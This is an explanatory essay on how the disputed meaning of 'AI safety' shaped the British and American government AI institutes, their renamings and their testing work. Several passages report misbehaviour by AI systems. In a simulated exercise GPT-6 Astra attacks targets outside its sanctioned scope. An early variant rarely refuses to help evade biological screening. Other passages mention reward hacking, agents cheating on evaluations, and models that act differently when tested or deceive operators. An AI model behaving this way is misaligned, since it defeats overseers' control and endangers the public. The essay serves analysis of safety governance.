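# How the disputed meaning of "AI safety" shaped government AI safety institutes

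## What are the government AI safety institutes, and what can "safety" mean?

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, usually without the power to regulate. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, during the week of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and other governments followed. The institutes mostly study frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which only a few companies can afford to build.

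Both founding countries, Britain and the United States, have since removed "safety" from their institutes' names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 (the abbreviation "UK AISI" fits both names). The American centre, part of the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has changed its name twice. People still disagree about how the renaming affected the institutes, partly because they have always meant different things by "safety".

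### One model's passage through an institute

OpenAI released its flagship model GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. UK AISI had tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November with the cyber safeguards switched off, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). An institute needs an agreement with the developer to run this kind of test. Ordinary customers get a model that has been trained to refuse certain requests, along with separate programs, called classifiers, that screen its inputs and outputs. To find out what the model could do for someone who got past these protections, a tester needs a copy without them, and only the developer can supply one as long as it keeps the model on its own computers.

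The test was a cyber range, a simulated company network that the model tries to take over without human help. UK AISI has had to keep building harder ones. In April 2026, the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to finish "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. That network was small and weakly defended. The institute spent five months working with the security firm SpecterOps on the next range, Zero Energy, which followed good defensive practice and had no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, with the median run taking 15.4 hours and costing $168. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

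The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, cautioned that results with the safeguards off do not describe the product the public uses. The simulated network also had no active defenders, and a setup error had given the models extra starting access. Even so, the institute judged that the results supported OpenAI's rating of the model's cyber capability as "Critical", the top level on the company's scale.

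The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, issued advice the same day. It had also reviewed the range's design. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the NCSC argued that frontier models had changed how every organisation should calculate its risk. According to KBY Technologies' summary, *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), it advised organisations to expose less to the internet and install security patches within hours.

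By then the model had been on sale for two weeks. UK AISI could not have delayed or stopped its release, because it doesn't license models and has no power to block them. The government said in the institute's founding paper of November 2023 that it was not a regulator. The developer decides whether to release a model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company applied its own rules to the preceding model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI judged both that the model had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release. It had also chosen to delay parts of the model's development. The American centre is in the same position and works through voluntary agreements. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, told an audience in May 2025 that "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*,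 which cites the trade paper Deadline.

An institute has no power over developers, but it can give them information they may want to act on. The clearest case with GPT-6.2 Astra comes from outside government. In *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio (2026) said it received several variants of the model from 26 October. It found that an early variant, with the outer classifiers disabled, rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a new variant that refused every such request. SecureBio is a private group with no legal authority, so finding faults does not require a government institute. However, a government institute has direct access to ministers, the NCSC and people with security clearances.

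### The names and who made them

Ministers, a Commerce Secretary and a president named and renamed the British and American institutes by announcement or order. Neither institute was founded by legislation.

| Name | In use | Host | Legal or administrative basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute (UK) | November 2023 to February 2025 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Ministerial decision; successor to the Frontier AI Taskforce |
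| AI Security Institute (UK) | Since February 2025 | Same department | Ministerial decision; written statement to Parliament, 24 February 2025 |
| US AI Safety Institute | November 2023 to June 2025 | NIST, Department of Commerce | Commerce Department decision, in support of President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (revoked January 2025) |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | June 2025 to autumn 2026 | NIST, Department of Commerce | Commerce Secretary's announcement, under the president's direction |
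| Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Since autumn 2026 | NIST, Department of Commerce | Same centre; new name in line with the executive order on "Super Intelligence", 29 September 2026 |

The last change came from an executive order on vocabulary and had little to do with the centre itself. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official documents and communications, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. The order leaves existing laws unchanged, according to Free Press Journal's *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'* (2026). NIST's general page on AI, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), carries a modification date of 30 September, the day after the order.

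### Five meanings of "safety"

The oldest meaning is engineering reliability, in which a system is safe if it does its job correctly under the conditions it will meet. Testers typically give the system tasks with known answers and count its errors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical document released with the model, reports such tests on health questions and on hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. The work needs statisticians, safety engineers and subject experts such as doctors. Standards bodies, insurers, product regulators and companies whose customers want assurance are likely to support it, and it rarely divides political parties.

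For a second group, a safe system does not cause societal harms, meaning discrimination, misinformation, loss of privacy and other damage spread thinly over many people in ordinary use. A single answer seldom proves such harm, so an auditor might submit thousands of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the scores. Social scientists, lawyers and privacy specialists do this work, and civil rights groups, consumer organisations and trade unions support it. Since 2025, American conservatives have also used the word "bias" to complain of a political slant in models' answers.

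Misuse prevention aims to stop people with bad intentions from using a model to help them build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, break into a network or commit fraud. Testers measure "uplift", the help a model gives beyond what the person could have found or done anyway, and they try to trick the model into answering requests it would normally refuse. Zero Energy and SecureBio's screening test both belong in this category. The relevant experts are virologists, chemists and professional hackers. Defence and interior ministries are obvious allies, and developers can be too, because this view places the blame on someone else.

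Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop. Misuse tests mostly measure what a model can do, but tests for loss of control must also measure what it tends to do when nobody has asked for harm, which is harder. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that, in a wholly simulated cyber exercise, the model attacked targets outside the exercise more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. OpenAI's own test had suggested the opposite. The company placed decoy targets around very hard tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol went for them in 56% of trials, while GPT-6 Astra never did. The two set-ups differed, and within a week of release OpenAI amended its system card to warn that an absence of failures in its tests did not establish reliability elsewhere. A tendency measured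 in one artificial setting may not carry over to another, especially if the model can tell that it is being tested. Machine-learning researchers do most of this work, and their allies are scientists worried about catastrophic risk, the foundations that fund those scientists, and many employees of AI companies.

The national security meaning of "safety" concerns whose model it is and which state gains. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the American centre's tasks, which include assessing adversaries' systems for backdoors (hidden ways in), tracking international competition and ensuring American dominance of technical standards. A typical example of its work is its assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026 for anyone to download. Such work needs intelligence analysts as well as engineers, and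 it appeals to defence committees and politicians who want a harder line on China. This meaning overlaps with misuse when the weapon involved is serious enough. But it also covers a flawless American model that gives every user the same polite and accurate answers, because a rival might steal or overtake it.

### Accidents and adversaries

Engineering textbooks usually use "safety" for protection against accidents and "security" for protection against adversaries who choose to cause damage. Suppose a plant has two independent pressure valves, and each jams on one day in a thousand. Both will jam on the same day about once in a million days, so adding the second valve makes it a thousand times less likely that the plant is left without a working valve. But a saboteur familiar with the plant would jam both on the same night. The failures are then no longer independent, so their probabilities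 can't simply be multiplied, and the defender has to consider the attacker's knowledge, goals and resources.

Under this scheme, reliability is clearly a safety matter and misuse a security matter. Loss of control is harder to classify. It looks like an accident because no outsider attacks, yet a capable system that looks for ways around a restriction presents its operator with much the same problem as an intruder. In practice, OpenAI treats misuse and loss of control together. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra described stronger protections against harmful cyber actions "whether that's due to misuse or misalignment", misalignment being the company's word for a model pursuing ends its makers did not intend. An institute with "security" in its name can therefore keep studying loss of control without stretching the term much. Societal harms fit the scheme even less well. If a lending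 model turns down one ethnic group more often than another, it has not malfunctioned in the engineer's sense and may be working just as its designers planned. Nobody has attacked it either, so neither "safety" nor "security" covers the harm.

Before it had a safety institute, NIST treated safety as one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. Its AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, listed them as valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed. It defined "safe" narrowly, taking the definition from an international standard: under defined conditions, the system should not endanger human life, health, property or the environment. "Secure" meant that a system keeps its confidentiality, integrity and availability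 against unauthorised access and use, and "resilient" meant that it withstands unexpected events or changes. Fairness covered equality, equity and discrimination. NIST also warned that the characteristics can conflict, for example when improving privacy reduces accuracy. Ten months later, a new institute inside NIST was named after safety.

### One answer under five definitions

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to make a pesticide that is chemically related to a nerve agent, and the chatbot gives full and correct instructions.

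An engineer who cares about reliability passes the answer, because a wrong temperature might have injured someone and a refusal would have failed a legitimate chemist. OpenAI measures needless refusals alongside harmful answers because refusals can fail legitimate users. A misuse specialist considers the answer dangerous because it is accurate, and would have preferred a muddled one. The specialist also asks how much more the answer helped the user than a library would have. Improving the model's chemistry therefore raises its score on the reliability test and lowers its score on the misuse test.

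Under the other meanings of "safety", judging the answer requires facts outside its text. An auditor of societal harms would want to know whether the chatbot answers a question in English but refuses the same question in Urdu, or whether the company keeps a record of who asked. Someone concerned with loss of control would care little about the chemistry, but would want to know whether the chatbot discussed synthesis against the operator's instructions, ordered the ingredients unasked, or feigned ignorance of chemistry when it recognised a test. An official concerned with national security might worry little about an answer that helps a hostile state that already has plenty of chemists, and far more if the model were a foreign one that anybody could download and run without any safeguards.

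The question "Is this a safe model?" therefore can't be answered until someone picks a definition. Lutnick raised this question in the May 2025 speech as one that a developer's customers would want a government body to help answer. A week later, he removed "safety" from the American centre's name.

### Name, mandate and work

The episode shows that an institute's name can be a poor guide to what it does. An institute has a name, a mandate (the tasks it is formally given) and the work its staff do from day to day, and each can change without the others changing.

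The American centre has a new name but almost the same mandate. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, of June 2025, set CAISI six tasks, including voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". CAISSI's list has the same six tasks, nearly word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI" and "NIST staff" in place of references to NIST's Information Technology Laboratory.

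The 2025 name was settled late. In the last days of May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that the administration planned to keep "safety" in the title, and that a draft press release gave the centre largely the same responsibilities as before. The story relies on two unnamed sources, only one of whom had seen the early draft. If it is right, officials considered names with and without "safety" while the centre's job stayed roughly the same. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie's reaction for Americans for Responsible Innovation also treated the change as a continuation of the core mission under a new name. The advocacy group supports such testing, so it had an interest in reading the change that way.

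The British change is harder to classify. In UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), the written statement of 24 February, then technology secretary Peter Kyle said the new name better described what the team had always done. He listed its concerns as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and assigned bias and discrimination to other parts of his department. He also announced a new criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, so the mandate grew in at least one direction. Kyle warned that risks might also come "from the models themselves", which left room for work on loss of control, and the simulated attacks of September 2026 show that the institute still does this work.

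An institute's work can also go beyond its mandate. None of CAISI's six tasks mentions American models that act against their operators, and the clause on covert, malicious behaviour concerns adversaries' systems. Yet the centre has published research on how AI agents cheat in evaluations, and late in 2026 NIST announced its guidance on incident readiness during the training and evaluation of models. Press releases and task lists are good evidence of an institute's name and mandate, but to learn what work it does, one has to read the tests and guidance it publishes. Even those leave out whatever it tells developers and ministers in private.

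## Why did the founders choose so broad a word?

Governments took the phrase "AI safety" from researchers who had never agreed on its meaning. Those who worried about accidents and loss of control had used it for years as the name of their field. Others worked in what is usually called AI ethics, studying harms that were already happening, such as discrimination and surveillance, and many of them distrusted the term. When Britain and the United States founded their institutes in November 2023, they promised to address both groups' concerns.

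### Two research traditions

The accident researchers got a technical programme in 2016, when Dario Amodei and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The paper describes its subject as "unintended and harmful behavior" that emerges from poor design (quoted in Harding and Kirk-Giannini, *What Is AI Safety?*, 2025). It illustrates five problems with an imaginary cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because its instructions don't mention vases (a negative side effect), or switch off its camera so that it no longer sees any mess (reward hacking). Its owner can't check every decision it makes (scalable oversight). It has to try new ways of cleaning without pushing a wet mop into an electrical socket (safe exploration), and habits it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory (distributional shift). None of these problems requires malicious intent or a very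 intelligent robot.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) connects the same problems to older fears about far more powerful systems. The broken vase, for instance, is a small version of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story about a superintelligent machine so intent on making paperclips that it uses up everything else. The field was still small when governments became interested. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) described a young community debating whether and when its fears would come true. It had workshops at the big machine-learning conferences but no conference of its own.

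Ethics researchers explain failures differently. Suppose a hiring model learns from a firm's past decisions and rejects women. A safety researcher would probably say the designers had given it the wrong objective. By Roytburg and Miller's account, an ethics researcher would see an old injustice repeated on a larger scale and ask whose interests the objective served. Better training methods alone won't answer that question, so ethics researchers also look to law, audits and giving the people affected a say.

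Ethics researchers argue that speculation about unlikely disasters takes money, talent and attention away from people whom AI is already harming. Engineers reply that they can't tell from a demand for "justice" or "inclusivity" what to change in a model. The ethics researchers' argument depends on money and attention being in fixed supply, and some events of 2023 suggested that they were. The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, observed in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023) that big AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing products. The timing suggests a link but doesn't establish that the cuts paid for the research.

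### Attempts to settle the meaning

Lazar and Nelson wanted to broaden the meaning of "safety" rather than abandon the word. In *Science* in July 2023, after Britain had announced its summit, they argued that the prevailing technical agenda was inadequate and that only a "sociotechnical" approach could limit the dangers of advanced AI. Lazar explains in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* that this means studying a model together with the social systems around it. Under this approach, a test of a medical chatbot would have to include the tired nurse who relies on it.

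The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini later proposed a simple definition: a research project belongs to AI safety if, and only if, it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They think most safety researchers would accept this if asked, but behave as if bias, misinformation and privacy were marginal topics. They defend the definition on the grounds that a field's boundaries affect who gets funding, who counts as an expert and whom politicians consult, so a boundary that leaves out some harms for no good reason will lead to worse decisions about all harms.

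The definition determines what belongs in the field but doesn't set priorities within it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want people to judge each project on its merits, and a government institute with limited staff would still have to decide whether to spend a week of testing on nerve agents or on loan applications. The definition also fits some of the five meanings of "safety" better than others, and it leaves out much of the national security meaning because a rival state's lead in AI is not in itself a harm that an AI system causes.

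In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) tried to find out what "AI safety" meant in practice by counting papers. They feared that if the term became synonymous with preventing human extinction, people who doubted that risk would turn against safety measures in general. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for work on AI or machine learning that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers this way and 117 more by following citations from 11 influential ones, and kept 383 after reading them. Of the eight kinds of risk they identified, the most common was noise and outliers, for example a classifier that fails because some of its training labels are wrong. The rarest was undesirable behaviour, such as agents resisting correction, and this category included the few papers that dealt directly with existential risk.

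The method partly explains the result, because a search for "robust" finds many ordinary engineering papers, while journal databases miss most of the preprints and online forums where people worried about loss of control tend to publish, as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge. Their count is good evidence that plenty of reliability research existed by 1 November 2023, when they closed the search and the Bletchley summit opened, but weaker evidence of what people meant when they called themselves AI safety researchers.

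Roytburg and Miller measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. They collected 102,329 papers published at 12 conferences from 2020 to 2025 and filtered them, first with 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then with a language model. That left 6,442 papers, of which 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords and 609 both. Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within a group. About 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between safety and ethics, and when Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, the share of collaborations within a group rose to 90.7%. However, 51% of the 4,564 authors had used keywords from both lists somewhere in their work, so the groups are less separate than they appear from the collaboration rate alone. A government that wanted "AI safety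 experts" could still have found enough of them in either group without inviting anyone from the other.

### What Britain promised

Britain's AI Safety Institute grew out of a £100 million body that the government first called the Foundation Model Taskforce and then the Frontier AI Taskforce, neither name including the word "safety". Rishi Sunak announced the institute at the Royal Society on 26 October, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). He promised that it would explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme ones.

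But Sunak did not mention bias when he listed the dangers that had persuaded him to act. He started with chemical and biological weapons, then named terrorism, cyberattacks, disinformation, fraud and child sexual abuse. He put loss of control last, as an unlikely but extreme case that nobody needed to lose sleep over. Although social harms such as bias were part of what he offered the public, they therefore had little to do with why he founded the institute.

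Sunak did not explain why he chose the word "safety". He may have chosen it because it was already in the summit's title. It also suited his argument. He told his audience several times that he would keep them safe, and in the same speech he refused to "rush to regulate". An institute that tested AI for safety let him promise protection without passing a law. Although that promise was broad enough to include social and ethical risks, Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute objected the same day, in Oxford Sparks' *Expert Comment* (2023), that Sunak was treating AI as a mystery and ignoring years of research on those risks.

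A week later the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave Parliament the details. It set four priorities for early evaluations:

1. Dual-use capabilities, meaning help with cybercrime, biology, chemistry, disinformation campaigns or getting hold of weapons.
2. Societal impacts, including psychological effects, loss of privacy, biased outputs and systemic discrimination.
3. System safety and security, meaning how well a developer's safeguards stand up to attack.
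4. Loss of control, including a model's ability to deceive its operators or copy itself.

The list has no separate entry for reliability in the engineer's sense. National security appears mainly as a reason for the state to do the testing, since only governments have the sensitive knowledge that some tests require. Ministers wrote that "Both AI safety and security are in scope" fifteen months before Peter Kyle put "security" in the institute's name. They were careful about what the word "safety" would commit them to, and said the institute would not declare any system "safe".

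### What the United States promised

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on 30 October 2023. Its opening list of dangers reverses the order of Sunak's, starting with fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation, then moving to harm to workers and competition, and ending with national security.

Biden then set out eight principles, only one of which is that AI must be "safe and secure". Under it, he asked for tests to check that systems work as intended and withstand misuse, and he named biotechnology, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure among the most pressing security risks. Workers, civil rights, consumer protection and privacy each have a separate principle. Biden thus treated discrimination as a serious problem with AI but mostly not a safety problem, much as NIST had separated safety from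 fairness in its framework nine months earlier.

The order defines 33 terms, but "safety" is not one of them. Its definition of a "dual-use foundation model" did most to shape the testing. The term covers large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, for example by making it much easier for non-experts to produce CBRN weapons, by enabling powerful cyberattacks, or by evading human control through deception. NIST had 270 days to write guidelines for testing such models and to start work on benchmarks, and the order named cybersecurity and biosecurity as areas of concern. Bias entered the testing programme through the definition of "AI red-teaming", a structured search for a system's flaws, including discriminatory outputs.

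Vice President Kamala Harris deliberately used the word much more broadly two days later, when she announced the US AI Safety Institute at the American embassy in London. A briefing note that the White House gave reporters shortly before the speech lists "Defining AI Safety" as the first goal (American Presidency Project, 2023). In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Harris said the definition had to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals and communities.

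Harris began with AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons, which she said people often called existential threats. She then asked whether it was also existential for a pensioner to lose his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, or for a young father to go to prison because of biased facial recognition. Her other examples were a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, and a public that can no longer tell fact from fiction. Her examples cover reliability, societal harms and misuse, but she did not mention AI systems escaping human control. Her phrase "threats to humanity as a whole" could include it, though AI serves as a weapon in both of the threats she named, cyberattacks and bioweapons.

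In two days, "safety" had gone from naming one of eight principles to naming nearly the whole programme. The contrast with the summit was clear at the time. In *UK summit tackles the risks from cutting-edge AI*, Chan and Lawless (2023) reported for the Associated Press that 28 nations had agreed to work together on potentially "catastrophic" risks from frontier AI, while Harris wanted more action on present harms.

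Nelson made the comparison more sharply in an interview the following March, reported in Albergotti's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (2024) for the news site Semafor. She said that Britain had tried to narrow an established, broad idea of safety to technical questions about future systems, and that Harris had restored it. This is only partly fair to the British, whose launch paper included bias, discrimination and psychological harm, and proposed to study some effects after release. But the paper did narrow the range of systems, since the institute would look only at the most advanced ones. The algorithms that cancel a health plan or misidentify a suspect are usually older and simpler, so Harris's most memorable cases would have fallen outside its work.

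They did not obviously fall within the American institute's work either. In its May 2024 strategy, quoted by Harding and Kirk-Giannini, the institute gave its purpose as understanding and mitigating the "risks of advanced AI". This wording does not rank one harm above another, but "advanced" limits the field much as the British paper had. The rest of the argument was about the benefits of safety. The US Department of Commerce said the strategy had two core principles, that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science, and its announcement added that "Safety fosters innovation". The administration wanted companies to cooperate voluntarily, so it had good reason to present safety this way.

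The president's outside advisers thought the institute should go further. In the same month, the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee's *Findings & Recommendations* (2024) declared that "AI safety is expansive". It urged the institute to cover harms from simple automated decision systems as well as frontier models, and warned it against concentrating on any single aspect. An institute that took this broad definition literally would have had to invent many of its methods. The committee cited one count in which 86% of evaluations of generative AI measured what a system could do, rather than how people used it or how it affected society, and another in which safety research of every kind made up 2% of AI research.

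| Founding text | Which meaning comes first | What else it covers | What is faint or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunak's speech, October 2023 | Misuse | Loss of control, societal harms, national security | Reliability |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Societal harms | Reliability, misuse, national security | Loss of control, which appears in one definition |
| Harris's speech, November 2023 | Misuse | Societal harms, reliability | Loss of control is only implied; military AI comes up separately |
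| UK government's launch paper, November 2023 | Misuse | Societal harms, loss of control, national security | Reliability |
| US institute's strategy, May 2024 | None in the statement of purpose | "Risks of advanced AI" | The statement leaves the kinds of risk open |

### The quarrel over Paul Christiano

The institute's choice of staff raised the question of what it should prioritize. In March 2024 the news site VentureBeat reported, in *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher*, that employees and scientists at NIST had threatened to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano. He had pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers, and had founded a non-profit that works on keeping future systems in line with human interests. He also had ties to effective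 altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, many of whose members prioritize preventing an AI catastrophe. According to the story, NIST staff feared that these ties would compromise the institute's objectivity.

The central claims come from anonymous sources. VentureBeat attributed the threats to "at least two sources with direct knowledge", one of whom said that officials had rushed the hiring and kept it quiet. VentureBeat also reported that the order had come directly from Gina Raimondo, the Commerce Secretary. It did not say how many staff were involved, name any of them or report any resignations. Raimondo, Christiano and the institute's director had not commented when the story appeared.

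The only person who spoke on the record was Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, who did not work at NIST. He called Christiano "extremely qualified" for the tasks on CBRN weapons in Biden's order. He also said he understood why NIST's scientists might be apprehensive, since they were used to methodical measurement and the institute was to evaluate hypothetical risks. His comments make the story more plausible but don't confirm that anyone threatened to leave. Members of the House Science Committee from both parties had already written to NIST in December 2023 to complain about a lack of transparency in its plans for research grants, according to a Politico report that VentureBeat quoted. VentureBeat linked the letter to a possible grant for the RAND Corporation, a think tank with connections to effective altruism.

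The appointment went ahead on 16 April, when the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* named Christiano Head of AI Safety. His job was to design and run tests of frontier models, with a focus on "capabilities of national security concern". Critics had worried that he was preoccupied with loss of control, but his published duties mostly concerned the dangers that defence officials worry about. Of the five people Raimondo appointed that day, only Christiano had model testing among his stated duties. Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford, was to handle relations with civil society. This suggests that the institute meant to measure dangerous capabilities first and to consult about the rest of Harris's spectrum.

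### The case for and against a broad word

Defenders of vague political words often argue that such words unite groups that would never agree on a precise one. In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie coined the term "essentially contested concept" for ideas such as democracy and art, and gave one reason why disputes over them last. The words carry praise, so rival groups all claim them and keep arguing about their proper use, with good reasons on every side. Hardly anyone wants to oppose "safety" either, and each group gains if its own work counts as safety.

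A word can be useful even when its meaning is disputed. In 1989 Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer described how amateur collectors, trappers and professional biologists built a natural history museum in Berkeley. They used the same specimens and maps but valued them for different reasons, and never had to agree on one. Star and Griesemer called such shared things "boundary objects". The idea only partly explains the launch of the institutes, because an institute's resources can't be shared the way the museum's specimens were. If an expert spends an hour on bioweapons, that hour isn't available for work on bias.

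The endorsements in the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* look very much like such a coalition. Dario Amodei, by then head of Anthropic, welcomed independent tests "across the spectrum of risks". Nick Clegg of Meta mentioned the challenges of both current AI and technology that did not exist yet, Brad Smith of Microsoft spoke of "safety and security", and Sam Altman of OpenAI referred to the risks of frontier systems. Each could find his own concern in the institute's remit. But Sunak had also ruled out quick regulation, and the institute could not block a product, so the companies might well have welcomed it under almost any name.

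The broad definition had less success with the people it should have won over. The press release includes 17 statements from governments, companies, universities and trade associations, but none from a trade union, a consumer organisation or a civil rights group. In America, Brian Chen of the research institute Data & Society remained wary even though Harris had made a point of including present harms. Chen (2023) noted in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* that many people had applauded her examples, but that the speech still tied policymaking firmly to "safe AI".

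The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee is a better example of how a broad term helped people agree. Its members included people from Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, Data & Society, and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, a trade union federation. A quorum approved the finding that AI safety ranged from discrimination to chemical, biological, radiological, or nuclear catastrophe. They reached agreement by asking the AI safety institute to neglect none of these problems, which left its director to decide what to do first.

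Several people warned that the arrangement was dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for years that AI could cause human extinction, told Albergotti that preventing extinction and making bank loans fair were different problems and needed different names. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which has long campaigned on existential risk, also wanted people to name the specific danger they had in mind. Someone who had attended the committee's March 2024 hearing on AI safety, whom Albergotti did not name, warned that if safety included content moderation, conservatives might come to see all of it as "woke AI". Mike Solana, a venture capital executive, was already saying that the confusion of terms was deliberate and benefited people "obsessed with the DEI stuff" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

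The history gives little support to Yudkowsky's guess that researchers on bias were broadening the word to kill off work on extinction, and he offered no evidence for it. Albergotti found that for most of the previous decade "AI safety" had been the informal term of a small group worried about catastrophe, and that people who studied bias had regarded themselves as working in a separate field. But American officials already used the term more broadly before the institutes existed. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, whose preparation Nelson led, had "safe and effective systems" as its first principle, which Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, reads as covering discrimination and bias. The institutes therefore inherited both the narrow meaning that Yudkowsky correctly attributed to the research field and the broader one that Nelson correctly attributed to government.

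Albergotti sided with those who wanted a narrower term. He asked readers to imagine that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which protects American workers from physical harm, also had to prevent discrimination, retrain people who had lost their jobs and cut carbon emissions. The comparison is a good argument against giving one agency too many tasks, but it has less to do with names, because an agency's duties can be broader or narrower than its name. He said the American institute's mandate stretched from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills, which sounds more like Biden's whole order than the testing guidelines it asked NIST to write.

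The events of early 2024 partly support the warning. Critics on opposite sides attacked the whole institute because of a single meaning of "safety". Solana objected to concerns about bias and diversity, while the people behind the VentureBeat story objected to the influence of those who feared extinction. But neither attack did much visible damage. Christiano got the job, and on the day of the VentureBeat story Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, announced up to $10 million for the institute.

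A narrower name would not have removed the risk. An institute openly devoted to loss of control would have had fewer allies and would have had to defend a subject for which the advisory committee still considered the evidence "largely speculative". An institute limited to weapons and cyberattacks would have been easier to defend, but Harris could not have presented it as an answer to biased facial recognition.

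Biden's Executive Order 14110 put civil rights, privacy and consumer protection under their own headings. His administration could have pursued all of them without calling any of them safety, and an opponent of its civil rights policy would have had no obvious reason to oppose NIST's tests for bioweapons. Harris gave up some of that separation when she used "AI safety" as the name for everything. Separate headings still couldn't stop a new president from revoking the entire order at once, as Trump did in January 2025.

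## Why did Britain replace "safety" with "security", and did the work change?

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, less than four weeks after Trump revoked Biden's order. Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that had replaced Sunak's Conservatives in July 2024, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of defence and foreign policy leaders. He gave the institute no new power over developers, and assured his audience that its testing was "not a barrier to market access".

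### What Kyle announced

In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said the new name matched what most people would expect such an institute to do. He said its scientists were studying whether AI could help people develop chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and how it "could undermine human control". They were not looking into freedom of speech or deciding what counted as bias or discrimination. He added that the scientists were not politicians and should not be.

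Kyle also gave the institute more to do. He set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office to study crimes such as using AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The institute would work with the defence ministry's science laboratory on research with both civilian and military uses. He told it to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether "closed" (kept on the developer's computers) or "open" (free for anyone to download).

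The UK government's press release that day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, named four risks: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It did not mention loss of control, which Kyle called potentially "catastrophic" in his speech.

The omission confused people. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, wrote in Fortune that the institute no longer appeared to be focusing on AI "running amok". Kyle's speech contradicts this, but anyone who had read only the press release could have made the same mistake. *UK changes AI ‘Safety’ to ‘Security’ Institute with new cybercrime, CSAM remit* (2025), from the regulatory news service MLex, described the same announcement as an expansion beyond the more existential risks to cover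 fraud and child abuse material as well.

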